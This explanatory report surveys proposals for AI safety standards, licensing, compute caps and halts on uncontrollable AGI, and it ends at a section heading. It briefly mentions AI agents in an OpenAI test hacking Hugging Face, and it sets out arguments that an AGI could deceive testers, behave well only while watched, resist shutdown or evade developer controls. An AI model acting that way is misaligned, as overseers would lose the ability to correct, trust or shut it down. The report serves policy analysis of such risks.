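# Proposals for National AI Safety Standards and for Halting AGI That Cannot Be Controlled

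## What the proposals ask for and the terms they use

National AI safety standards would be legal requirements that developers must meet before they train or release advanced AI. Many supporters of such standards also want governments to halt artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across most cognitive tasks, unless its developers can show that people could control it. A standard that required evidence of control would by itself stop any system for which nobody had that evidence.

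Nearly all the proposals start from the claim that companies are closer to building AGI than anyone is to knowing how to control it. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by popular video creators, opens with the claim that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it." Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on extreme risks from technology since 2014, makes the argument at greater length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He points out that developers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well on a task, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation.

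If the claim about timing is right, a regulator who must prove a system dangerous before acting will tend to act too late. So the proposals put the burden of proof on the developer. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, told US senators in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that developers should have to prove a system suitable for deployment before they deploy it. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wanted companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it. Someone could accept the claim about timing and still reject this burden, for instance because they think developers will learn to control these systems only by building them.

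### The terms

AGI has never had a settled meaning. Aguirre mentions a contract in which, according to leaked documents, OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion. His own definition combines autonomy (acting without help), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He reserves the term "full" AGI for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard no single person meets. Most of the proposals need only a simpler definition, a system that performs at expert level across most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute adds that the system acts autonomously.

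Aguirre would keep what he calls Tool AI legal. The term covers systems that stay controllable, with stronger assurance of this for riskier systems. They are often controllable because they are narrow or do not act on their own. One of his examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human and does nothing else.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but small differences in wording have a large effect on which systems count. Aguirre defines it as a system that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's campaign definition, which requires only that the system outperform every human at most cognitive tasks. This is close to what Aguirre calls full AGI, so a ban on superintelligence as the campaign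 defines it could cover much of what other people call AGI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models with very large amounts of compute, or computing power, which they measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that training the leading models took about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By his reckoning, everyone on Earth doing one sum every five seconds without rest would need around a billion years to match that. The speed at which a model runs is measured separately, in operations per second (FLOP/s). At roughly 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a model can handle text as fast as a person does. Regulators like compute as a measure because they can count it, but their real concern is capability. The two are only loosely related, because better algorithms let developers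 get the same result from fewer operations.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the development of the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described the end point as an AI that develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, but by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and people kept an advantage mainly in choosing which problems to work on. This matters for every rule discussed below, because if a regulator needs months to test one generation of AI, the next may replace it before the tests are finished.

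Control is the term with the least agreed meaning. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who called loss of control "poorly defined to date." In plain terms, control means being able to steer a system, correct it when it goes wrong and shut it down. The same paper includes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that focuses on correction. Under that definition, operators have lost control when they can neither prevent unwanted outcomes nor return the system to an earlier safe state. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a coalition's March 2026 statement that appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, adds that people need both the authority and the capacity to override an AI, and that operators of powerful systems must be able to shut them down promptly.

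An off-switch does not guarantee control, because people can lose control of an AI that does not resist them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes between active and passive loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. In active loss, the AI circumvents or opposes oversight, while in passive loss, its decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can usefully oversee them, though the off-switch may still work.

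Writers also disagree about how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. Under one definition in that paper, developers have lost control as soon as they cannot reliably predict or steer a system. The much stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that AI operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Aguirre wrote in September 2026 that companies had "already lost control of their products," a few months after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the software company Hugging Face. He was right by the looser definition, but the hack alone would not be enough to support his claim under the stricter one.

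Most of these proposals place the burden of proof on developers, so a system also counts as uncontrollable if its developers cannot show that they control it, even if it would have obeyed every instruction. Aguirre says that showing control would require a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers supply in other safety-critical fields.

### How the instruments differ

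A safety standard specifies what a product must do, and the manufacturer may sell any product that meets it. Rules for car brakes work this way. Licensing goes further by requiring a regulator to approve each product beforehand, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines. A compute cap limits the computing power that any AI system may use, including systems that would be safe above the limit. Nobody has to judge each system individually, which is both the attraction of a cap and the main complaint against it.

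A "halt" stops development and can be either a pause or a ban. A pause is meant to be temporary, as when aviation authorities ground a type of aircraft until the manufacturer has fixed a fault. A ban has no end date, as with government bans on lead in petrol for cars. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development, much as a catch quota lets a fishing fleet keep working at a rate the stock can bear. A treaty can contain any of these rules. Under a treaty, several countries bind themselves at once and check on one another, as they did when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

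| Instrument | Who must act | What triggers the rule | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Lawmakers set it; developers meet it | A system falls within the class covered | Revision or repeal |
| Licence | Developer applies; regulator decides | A plan to train or release a covered system | Approval, for that system only |
| Compute cap | Lawmakers set it; developers and data centres obey | Training or running a model above the set number | A decision to raise the number |
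| Pause | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | A date, an event or a level of capability | A set date or a stated condition |
| Ban | Lawmakers and an enforcement agency | Work on the forbidden kind of AI | A new decision to lift it |
| Pacing | The leading companies together, or governments | Capabilities growing faster than safeguards | Safeguards catching up |
| Treaty | National governments | Entry into force among enough countries | Its own terms, or withdrawal |

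News reports often obscure these differences. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industrywide pause. In the passage quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic says only that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and a company can support having that option without ever using it.

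### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The public campaign for a halt began in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." AI research in general could continue. The letter cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities, as precedents.

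The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including that of Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, but no leading lab paused and no government stepped in. The request was also weak because it set a minimum length for the pause without requiring the protocols to be finished. A lab could have complied by waiting until the autumn, then resumed with the protocols half written. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't commit them to any specific action.

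In October 2023, Tegmark replaced the waiting period with a condition in his statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held with experts and executives. The statement sorts AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems (which may equal the brightest human minds) and uncontrollable systems, by which he meant superintelligence. Highly capable general-purpose systems and narrow systems for high-risk uses would need independent audits and a licence before deployment. Uncontrollable systems would get no licence even for development, at least until everyone could be "absolutely certain" that adequate protocols existed.

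He also asked for:

- cybersecurity standards, with registration of large purchases of computing hardware and of large training runs
- one federal authority for general-purpose AI
- liability for the harm that such systems cause
- more public money for safety research

Much of the statement presents regulation as good for the industry. Tegmark argued that Americans fly and take medicines with confidence because Congress created agencies to check aircraft and drugs. He cited nuclear power as a warning, blaming inadequate oversight for the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, after which US authorities approved no new nuclear plants for over thirty years.

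Tegmark calls superintelligence uncontrollable "by definition," but also allows that it could be licensed one day. If the definition holds, no protocol could ever qualify for that licence. Later versions of the proposal mostly drop the definition and keep the licensing test.

Congress did not create a licensing system. Less than a week after the forum, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Meanwhile, Tegmark had broadened what he wanted to stop. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reports that in Lisbon in November 2024 he called AGI itself "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable." He proposed that the United States and China each adopt binding safety standards at home and then press other countries to stop AGI as well. Part of the change is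 only in wording, because he now used "AGI" to mean AI smarter than humans.

On October 22, 2025, the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence that asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The statement gives no dates. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry, and five Nobel laureates.

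The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's reading fits the condition about scientific consensus better than the one about the public, because a superintelligence that every scientist judged safe would stay illegal for as long as most people did not want it. The sentence also does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

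Alongside the Statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the last figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence," but the poll does not show that, because some of the other 95% may have been undecided.

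Support grew quickly, from more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, to 134,015 by August 2026, according to the institute's own count. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats both conditions almost word for word. The coalition behind it includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. Lawmakers have since written a prohibition into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In September 2026, amid wider calls to slow down, 22 heads of government, presidents and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks for mandatory testing before release but not for a ban.

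Some proposals call for binding national standards that tighten as the risk rises, as in the Future of Life Institute's tiers. Others call for mandatory testing with a power to block releases, legal limits on compute, or a statutory ban on superintelligence. Still others ask the leading companies to slow development, or seek an international treaty to halt it. Opponents of a halt reject the stronger measures, and some reject all of them. The recurring disagreements are over whether developers can show that an advanced AI is controllable, whether lawmakers can define the AI they want to ban, and whether one country can stop without giving another the lead.

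## National safety standards that rise with risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, with stricter legal requirements as the risk rises. The institute compares the tiers to US law's five schedules of controlled drugs and to the "AI Safety Levels" in Anthropic's safety policy, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic wrote its own levels and can change them, but the institute wants governments to make its tiers law because it expects competing companies to abandon any voluntary promise that puts them behind.

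### How the tiers work

A regulator would place a system in a tier by counting how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre uses the same properties to define AGI.

The Future of Life Institute calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not. Strong generality means that a system has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. Self-driving cars lack it, but GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and many video games without knowing the rules. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, and a general system must do so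 across a broad range of tasks. MuZero and OpenAI's o3 model meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

The institute gives three examples. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, beats any human at that one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it scores one and falls in Tier 1. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, also scores one because it would attempt almost any task but was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December 2024 but not yet fully released, was just as general and could answer PhD-level science questions, which put it in Tier 2.

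| Risk tier | Trigger | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Qualitative guarantees: safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the system, including black-box and white-box red-teaming |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority that has jurisdiction over the lab | Quantitative guarantees: national authorities wherever people can use the system approve a company assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels |
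| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | The lab's national authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantees: national authorities wherever people can use the system certify the company's formal verification that it meets its specifications, including cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill-switch and robustness to malicious use |
| 4 | More than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training, or more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s when running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the compute cap |

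Tier 4 ignores the count. A system that exceeds either number is illegal whatever it can do and however safe it is.

The lower tiers are milder than the institute's earlier demands. In 2023 the institute asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Under the institute's 2025 definitions, GPT-4 belongs in Tier 1 because it was general but neither autonomous nor expert. A company could therefore train another GPT-4 without telling anyone, and would only have to register the much stronger o3 to train it.

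Counting properties is simple, but it ignores a system's area of expertise. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses could be narrow and passive, which would put it in Tier 1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre, who included nearly the same tiers in his essay a month later, concedes in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. In particular, developers may find it hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

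His table, in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, allows for this by treating a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. The institute's definition covers only what the system can already do. Under that wording, a company might release a Tier 2 model that its customers could turn into a Tier 3 system with a little extra software.

Another difficulty is that the training requirements depend on how capable the finished system will be. A developer must register a Tier 2 system, or seek approval for a Tier 3 one, before anyone can measure its abilities, so the regulator would have to rely on a forecast, probably the developer's own.

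### From audits to proofs

Companies must meet stricter evidence requirements at each tier. In Tier 1, national authorities audit the system, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Black-box testers see only the system's inputs and outputs, while white-box testers can also examine its internal workings. Such an audit can find faults, but it does not give the probability of a serious failure.

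In Tier 2, the company must quantify the risk of major harm and persuade the authorities that it is low enough. The Future of Life Institute does not specify the permitted level of risk or define "major harm". It offers nuclear power and medicine as models. By its account, a US nuclear plant may operate only if government-appointed experts approve a company study that estimates the annual risk of a meltdown at less than one in a million. It also says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only drugs whose side effects fall below an acceptable level.

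Both descriptions simplify actual practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark for damage to a reactor core is looser, about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The FDA weighs side effects against a drug's benefits instead of setting a fixed limit, so it approves cancer drugs that would be far too toxic for treating headaches. The institute does not mention weighing benefits this way for AI. Read literally, Tier 2 would apply the same limit to a system that helps cure diseases as to one that writes advertisements.

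Tier 3 requires formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case within the specification. The company would have to prove, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. The Future of Life Institute justifies this stricter requirement by arguing that an AGI could deceive people, make long-term plans and pursue goals that by default include preserving itself. If so, a risk estimate based on good behaviour during tests would be unreliable, because the system might behave well only while being tested.

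The institute did not expect developers to prove such things about current neural networks. It hoped that AI would soon be able to write ordinary software to replace them, along with proofs about that software. Whether anyone can do this for a system as capable as an AGI is still disputed.

Aguirre's Tier 3 is more lenient. The table in *Keep the Future Human* requires a safety case for an AGI, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below the authorised level. It could include a proof, but one is not required. A company with a convincing risk estimate but no proof might therefore be able to release an AGI under Aguirre's rules, though it could not under the institute's. However, his list of specifications is slightly longer because it adds alignment with human values.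 He notes that the essay gives his own opinions, though they are compatible with the institute's official position.

### How a standard becomes a halt

No company may release a Tier 3 system until the authorities certify that it is controllable, and the Future of Life Institute writes of AGI in the same document that "we have no idea how to control it." If the institute is right, every application to certify an AGI will fail, and AGI will stay off the market until somebody solves the problem, even though nothing in the first four tiers bans it. The first valid proof would end the halt for the system concerned without another vote by lawmakers. A legislator who opposes a ban on AGI might well support requiring companies to show their products are safe.

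The halt applies to release and restricts training much less. Before training a Tier 3 system, a developer needs only an approved safety and security plan. It could therefore build an AGI it could not prove safe and keep it in the lab. Aguirre himself calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and judge their safety afterwards. He argues that once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. The institute's table also does not specify whether using an AGI only for a company's own research counts as deployment.

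The halt might also begin at a lower tier than the institute intended. As a Tier 2 system, o3 would have needed an approved numerical limit on its risk of major harm. The institute wrote that there were "many promising approaches" to producing such numbers, which falls short of having a working method. Without one, the authority could have kept o3 off the market or, if it was lenient, accepted a figure it could not check.

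Different authorities control training and release. Suppose a company in California wants to train a Tier 3 model and sell it in the United States, France and Brazil. The US authority would have to approve the company's plan before training began. Each of the three countries would then have to certify the company's proof before people there could use the model, but a refusal in Brazil would not prevent its release in France. A model that anyone can download is harder to fit into this scheme because people can use it everywhere. A literal reading of the scheme would require approval from every country, so one refusal might block publication. Aguirre wants no exemption for such models, and he thinks regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

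This division lets one government decide whether a model can be trained. If the US authority approved careless plans, France could keep the finished model out but could not stop anyone from building it. Aguirre criticises the European Union's AI Act on similar grounds. He says it fails to treat AGI as an unacceptable risk, and that its bans restrict only what companies deploy in the EU. He recognises that developers can usually get round a ban in one place by moving to another, so he would deal with forbidden development mainly through international agreement and have international bodies align national standards.

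### Liability and safe harbours

Regulation may also come too late. The AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and Aguirre doubts there is that much time. In the meantime, he wants lawmakers to change who pays when an advanced AI causes harm. He argues they could do this immediately, because AI developers are already liable for damage they cause and the change would not need detailed technical standards.

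Aguirre's rule would apply to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. The law would class building or running one as "abnormally dangerous", and the companies that create or host it would be strictly liable for any harm it causes. A victim would have to show that the system caused the harm, but not that a company had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the bill. The rule would not cover end users. Aguirre cites the transport of hazardous materials as a precedent, since carriers of explosives, petrol or radioactive waste already face strict liability.

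He thinks ordinary fault-based claims would fail against these systems. Many companies contribute to an AI product, and nobody fully understands how it works, so a victim would struggle to prove whose mistake caused the harm. The lawsuit might last for years and end in a fine too small to matter to a giant company. He would therefore also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most serious cases.

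The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* then provide several safe harbours. A developer returns to ordinary liability if its system meets any one of these descriptions:

- small, using at least ten times less compute than the Tier 4 limits, so no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training
- weak, which roughly means below human experts at its intended tasks
- narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks
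- passive, with very little ability to act or do complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification
- guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable, either by proof or by an analysis showing negligible expected harm

To claim a safe harbour, a developer must prepare a safety case, which a government agency or an auditor accredited by that agency must approve. If the claim is based on the system's size, the developer needs only credible estimates of the compute involved.

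Suppose a company is choosing between two expert, general-purpose research assistants to sell. One only answers scientists' questions, and the other plans and runs experiments by itself. If the company sells the question-answering assistant, it can claim that the system is passive, and anyone who sues must prove fault. If it sells the autonomous one, it must pay for any harm the system does unless it can produce the guarantee in the last item of the list. The autonomous assistant would have to be worth much more to customers to justify that liability.

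Aguirre hopes that most companies would then decide not to build full AGI until they could make it controllable. If some went ahead anyway, judges could issue injunctions against training or running a system that endangered the public. Once detailed regulation existed, complying with it could give a company a safe harbour.

Liability has serious weaknesses as a defence against catastrophe. A company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and there may be nobody left to sue after the disasters that worry Aguirre most. An executive who took reasonable care but turned out to be wrong would face no personal penalty. If better algorithms let a developer build an AGI with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the safe harbour for small systems would exempt that developer from strict liability, even though strict liability is meant to discourage such systems. Aguirre accepts that liability is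 the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and he expects licensing by a regulator to become the main safeguard against them.

### The demands of September 2026

In a statement on September 24, 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Aguirre made stronger demands, calling on every country to introduce licensing immediately and to make companies "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe, both pre-development and pre-release." Earlier that week, a UN-backed scientific panel had warned that existing AI safeguards were "unravelling".

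The important change is the timing of the guarantee. Under both versions of the 2025 table, an AGI developer needed an approved plan before training and evidence of control only before release. In the main text of his essay, Aguirre had already asked for guarantees before development in the top tier, and in 2026 he made this a general demand. It closes the gap that let a company keep an unproven AGI in its lab, but it is much harder to satisfy, because a company would have to guarantee the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet. With methods that reveal what a system can do only after training, a company could not give that guarantee, so the rule would stop training as well as release.

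His other demands were also stricter. In 2025 he had reserved criminal penalties for the worst cases of negligence or misconduct, but he now wanted executives to face criminal liability if their systems "cause significant harm," and he did not mention fault. He had suggested in a footnote to the essay that it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. By September 2026, a halt to recursive self-improvement was one of his four main demands. He also wanted countries to bar companies from their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements. The statement is a few paragraphs long and does not mention tiers, compute caps or formal proof. He may still support all of them, but a lawmaker could not tell from the statement what evidence would count as a guarantee.

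### Do the parallels with medicine and aviation hold?

A main argument for these standards is that other industries already have to meet similar ones. The Future of Life Institute writes that companies in every other sector, "from automobiles and pharmaceuticals to sandwiches," must provide satisfactory evidence of safety before selling to the public. Aguirre points to the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which he calls imperfect but vital to the success of the industries they regulate.

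Those agencies have information that an AI regulator would lack. Aviation authorities can use records of how often particular parts fail and decades of crash investigations. Drug regulators can use results from clinical trials, which companies run by methods the regulators already accept, on people whose bodies work much like those of future patients.

AI incident records are a poor basis for estimating risk. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which gives 362 documented AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Nobody can turn those totals into a rate, such as aviation's accidents per flight, without knowing how much people used AI each year. The rise might reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or better reporting. Even perfect records of minor failures would not reveal the chance of a catastrophe that has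 never happened. Wray wants safeguards in place before failures occur. They would limit what systems may do, where they may operate and how much autonomy they have, but Wray opposes restricting intelligence itself.

More testing would not fill the gap. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm by testing alone that an AI system meets the one-in-a-million annual limit that the institute attributes to nuclear plants. If the chance of disaster in a year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no disaster in *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, the regulator needs this chance to be no more than 0.05 when *p* equals one in a million, which requires about 3 million years without a disaster. A developer could shorten the wait by running many copies of the system at once, but the copies would share the same faults, so their results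 would not be independent. The test conditions would also have to match real use.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. The established methods also require a thorough understanding of how a system works inside. Nuclear engineers can estimate the odds of an accident they have never seen because they know how a reactor's parts fit together and how often each part fails. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way, as Aguirre himself stresses in arguing for regulation. The parallel with nuclear power is therefore weakest in Tier 2, where the institute relies on it most.

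Agreed test methods are more realistic. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* gives an example from cryptography, where the US standards institute, NIST, used an open process to choose new encryption methods that can withstand quantum computers. Outside experts trust the resulting standards because the process was open. The article proposes that a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, publish tests of what an AI system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

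Drug regulators also started without good methods. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Large controlled trials became routine only after a 1962 law required evidence that drugs worked. So a legal requirement can come before the science needed to meet it and push companies to develop that science. But lawmakers passed both laws after disasters from which the country could recover, and Aguirre does not expect them to have that chance with AGI.

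Supporters of the tiers can answer the complaint about missing accident data by pointing out that a proof does not need such data. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that even the most intelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do something provably impossible. Simple, reliable hardware can also check proofs with little computation, so a regulator could accept a valid proof from an AI it did not trust. This is a good reason to demand formal guarantees for AGI, where there might be no recovery from the first serious accident. It helps much less in Tier 2, where companies would still have to estimate risks. And since a proof covers only what the specification includes, somebody must first define exactly what "controllable" means.

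Aguirre's simpler reply is to presume that an AGI is abnormally dangerous if its developer has no safety case, so that the lack of data counts against the developer. At present, neither a regulator nor a developer could prove its case about whether a particular AGI would escape control, so whichever side carries the burden of proof is likely to lose. People who think the danger is small will object that the standard amounts to a ban on AGI. It does for any system whose developers have no evidence of control, and the institute intends that result.

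## Mandatory testing and the power to block a release

Another group of proposals would have a government agency, or testers it trusts, examine each frontier model for a few catastrophic dangers. The agency could keep a model off the market if it failed. Under these proposals, a company could release an AGI if the tests found nothing serious, whereas the Future of Life Institute's tiers would first require the company to prove it controllable.

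### Licensing in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from any company that broke its safety standards. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law along these lines. An independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents.

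Congress enacted neither idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes how federal concern shifted from safety to the dangers of overregulation. Altman's position also changed, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill covering models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have all failed, while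 milder ones that match what companies already do have become law.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In June 2026 he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for binding regulation, including a government power to block models.

He says he waited because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he writes that if a company fixes a rigid list for future models, it can spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. Laws are harder to change than company policies, so Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. He changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an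 Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. He thinks biological risks may come soon, and serious risks from AI acting autonomously not long after.

Amodei now compares frontier models to aircraft, and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to ensure that unsafe models are "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety." Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these thresholds at least annually, since developers may learn to train dangerous models with less compute.

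Each developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. It would publish its safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model it released, and an overall risk report at least every six months. It would have 15 days to tell the agency if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

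Within six months of the law passing, the developer would also have to bring in an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

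Anthropic then sets out how an agency might block or deter a model. The agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

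The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for these remedies. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own estimate of the risk and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

The framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Aviation regulators certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Anthropic asks developers to engage evaluators "regularly," and ties the evaluators' published review to the latest risk report, not to a particular launch. A company might therefore release a model months before it receives the outside verdict. Anthropic also presents the power to block a release as one of several options and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter,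 though Amodei's essay takes a firmer position.

If lawmakers bar the agency from using its own estimate of the risk, they leave another gap. An evaluator with plenty of time and access might still be unable to tell whether a model could escape control. Nobody would then have found a significant risk, so the agency would have no grounds to act, and the company could sell an AGI of unknown safety.

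Amodei accepts that stricter rules may become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon," if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft. His example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He doesn't propose a test for when that point has come.

### A block without a testing law

On June 12, 2026, two days after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order extended to foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic responded that it supported a power to block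 unsafe models, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

The department later withdrew the controls. In the same month the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme." On that view, Washington already blocks models, and a statute would mainly set what evidence it needs to do so and how a company can appeal. That is a good argument for legislation even for people who think the risks are exaggerated.

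### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

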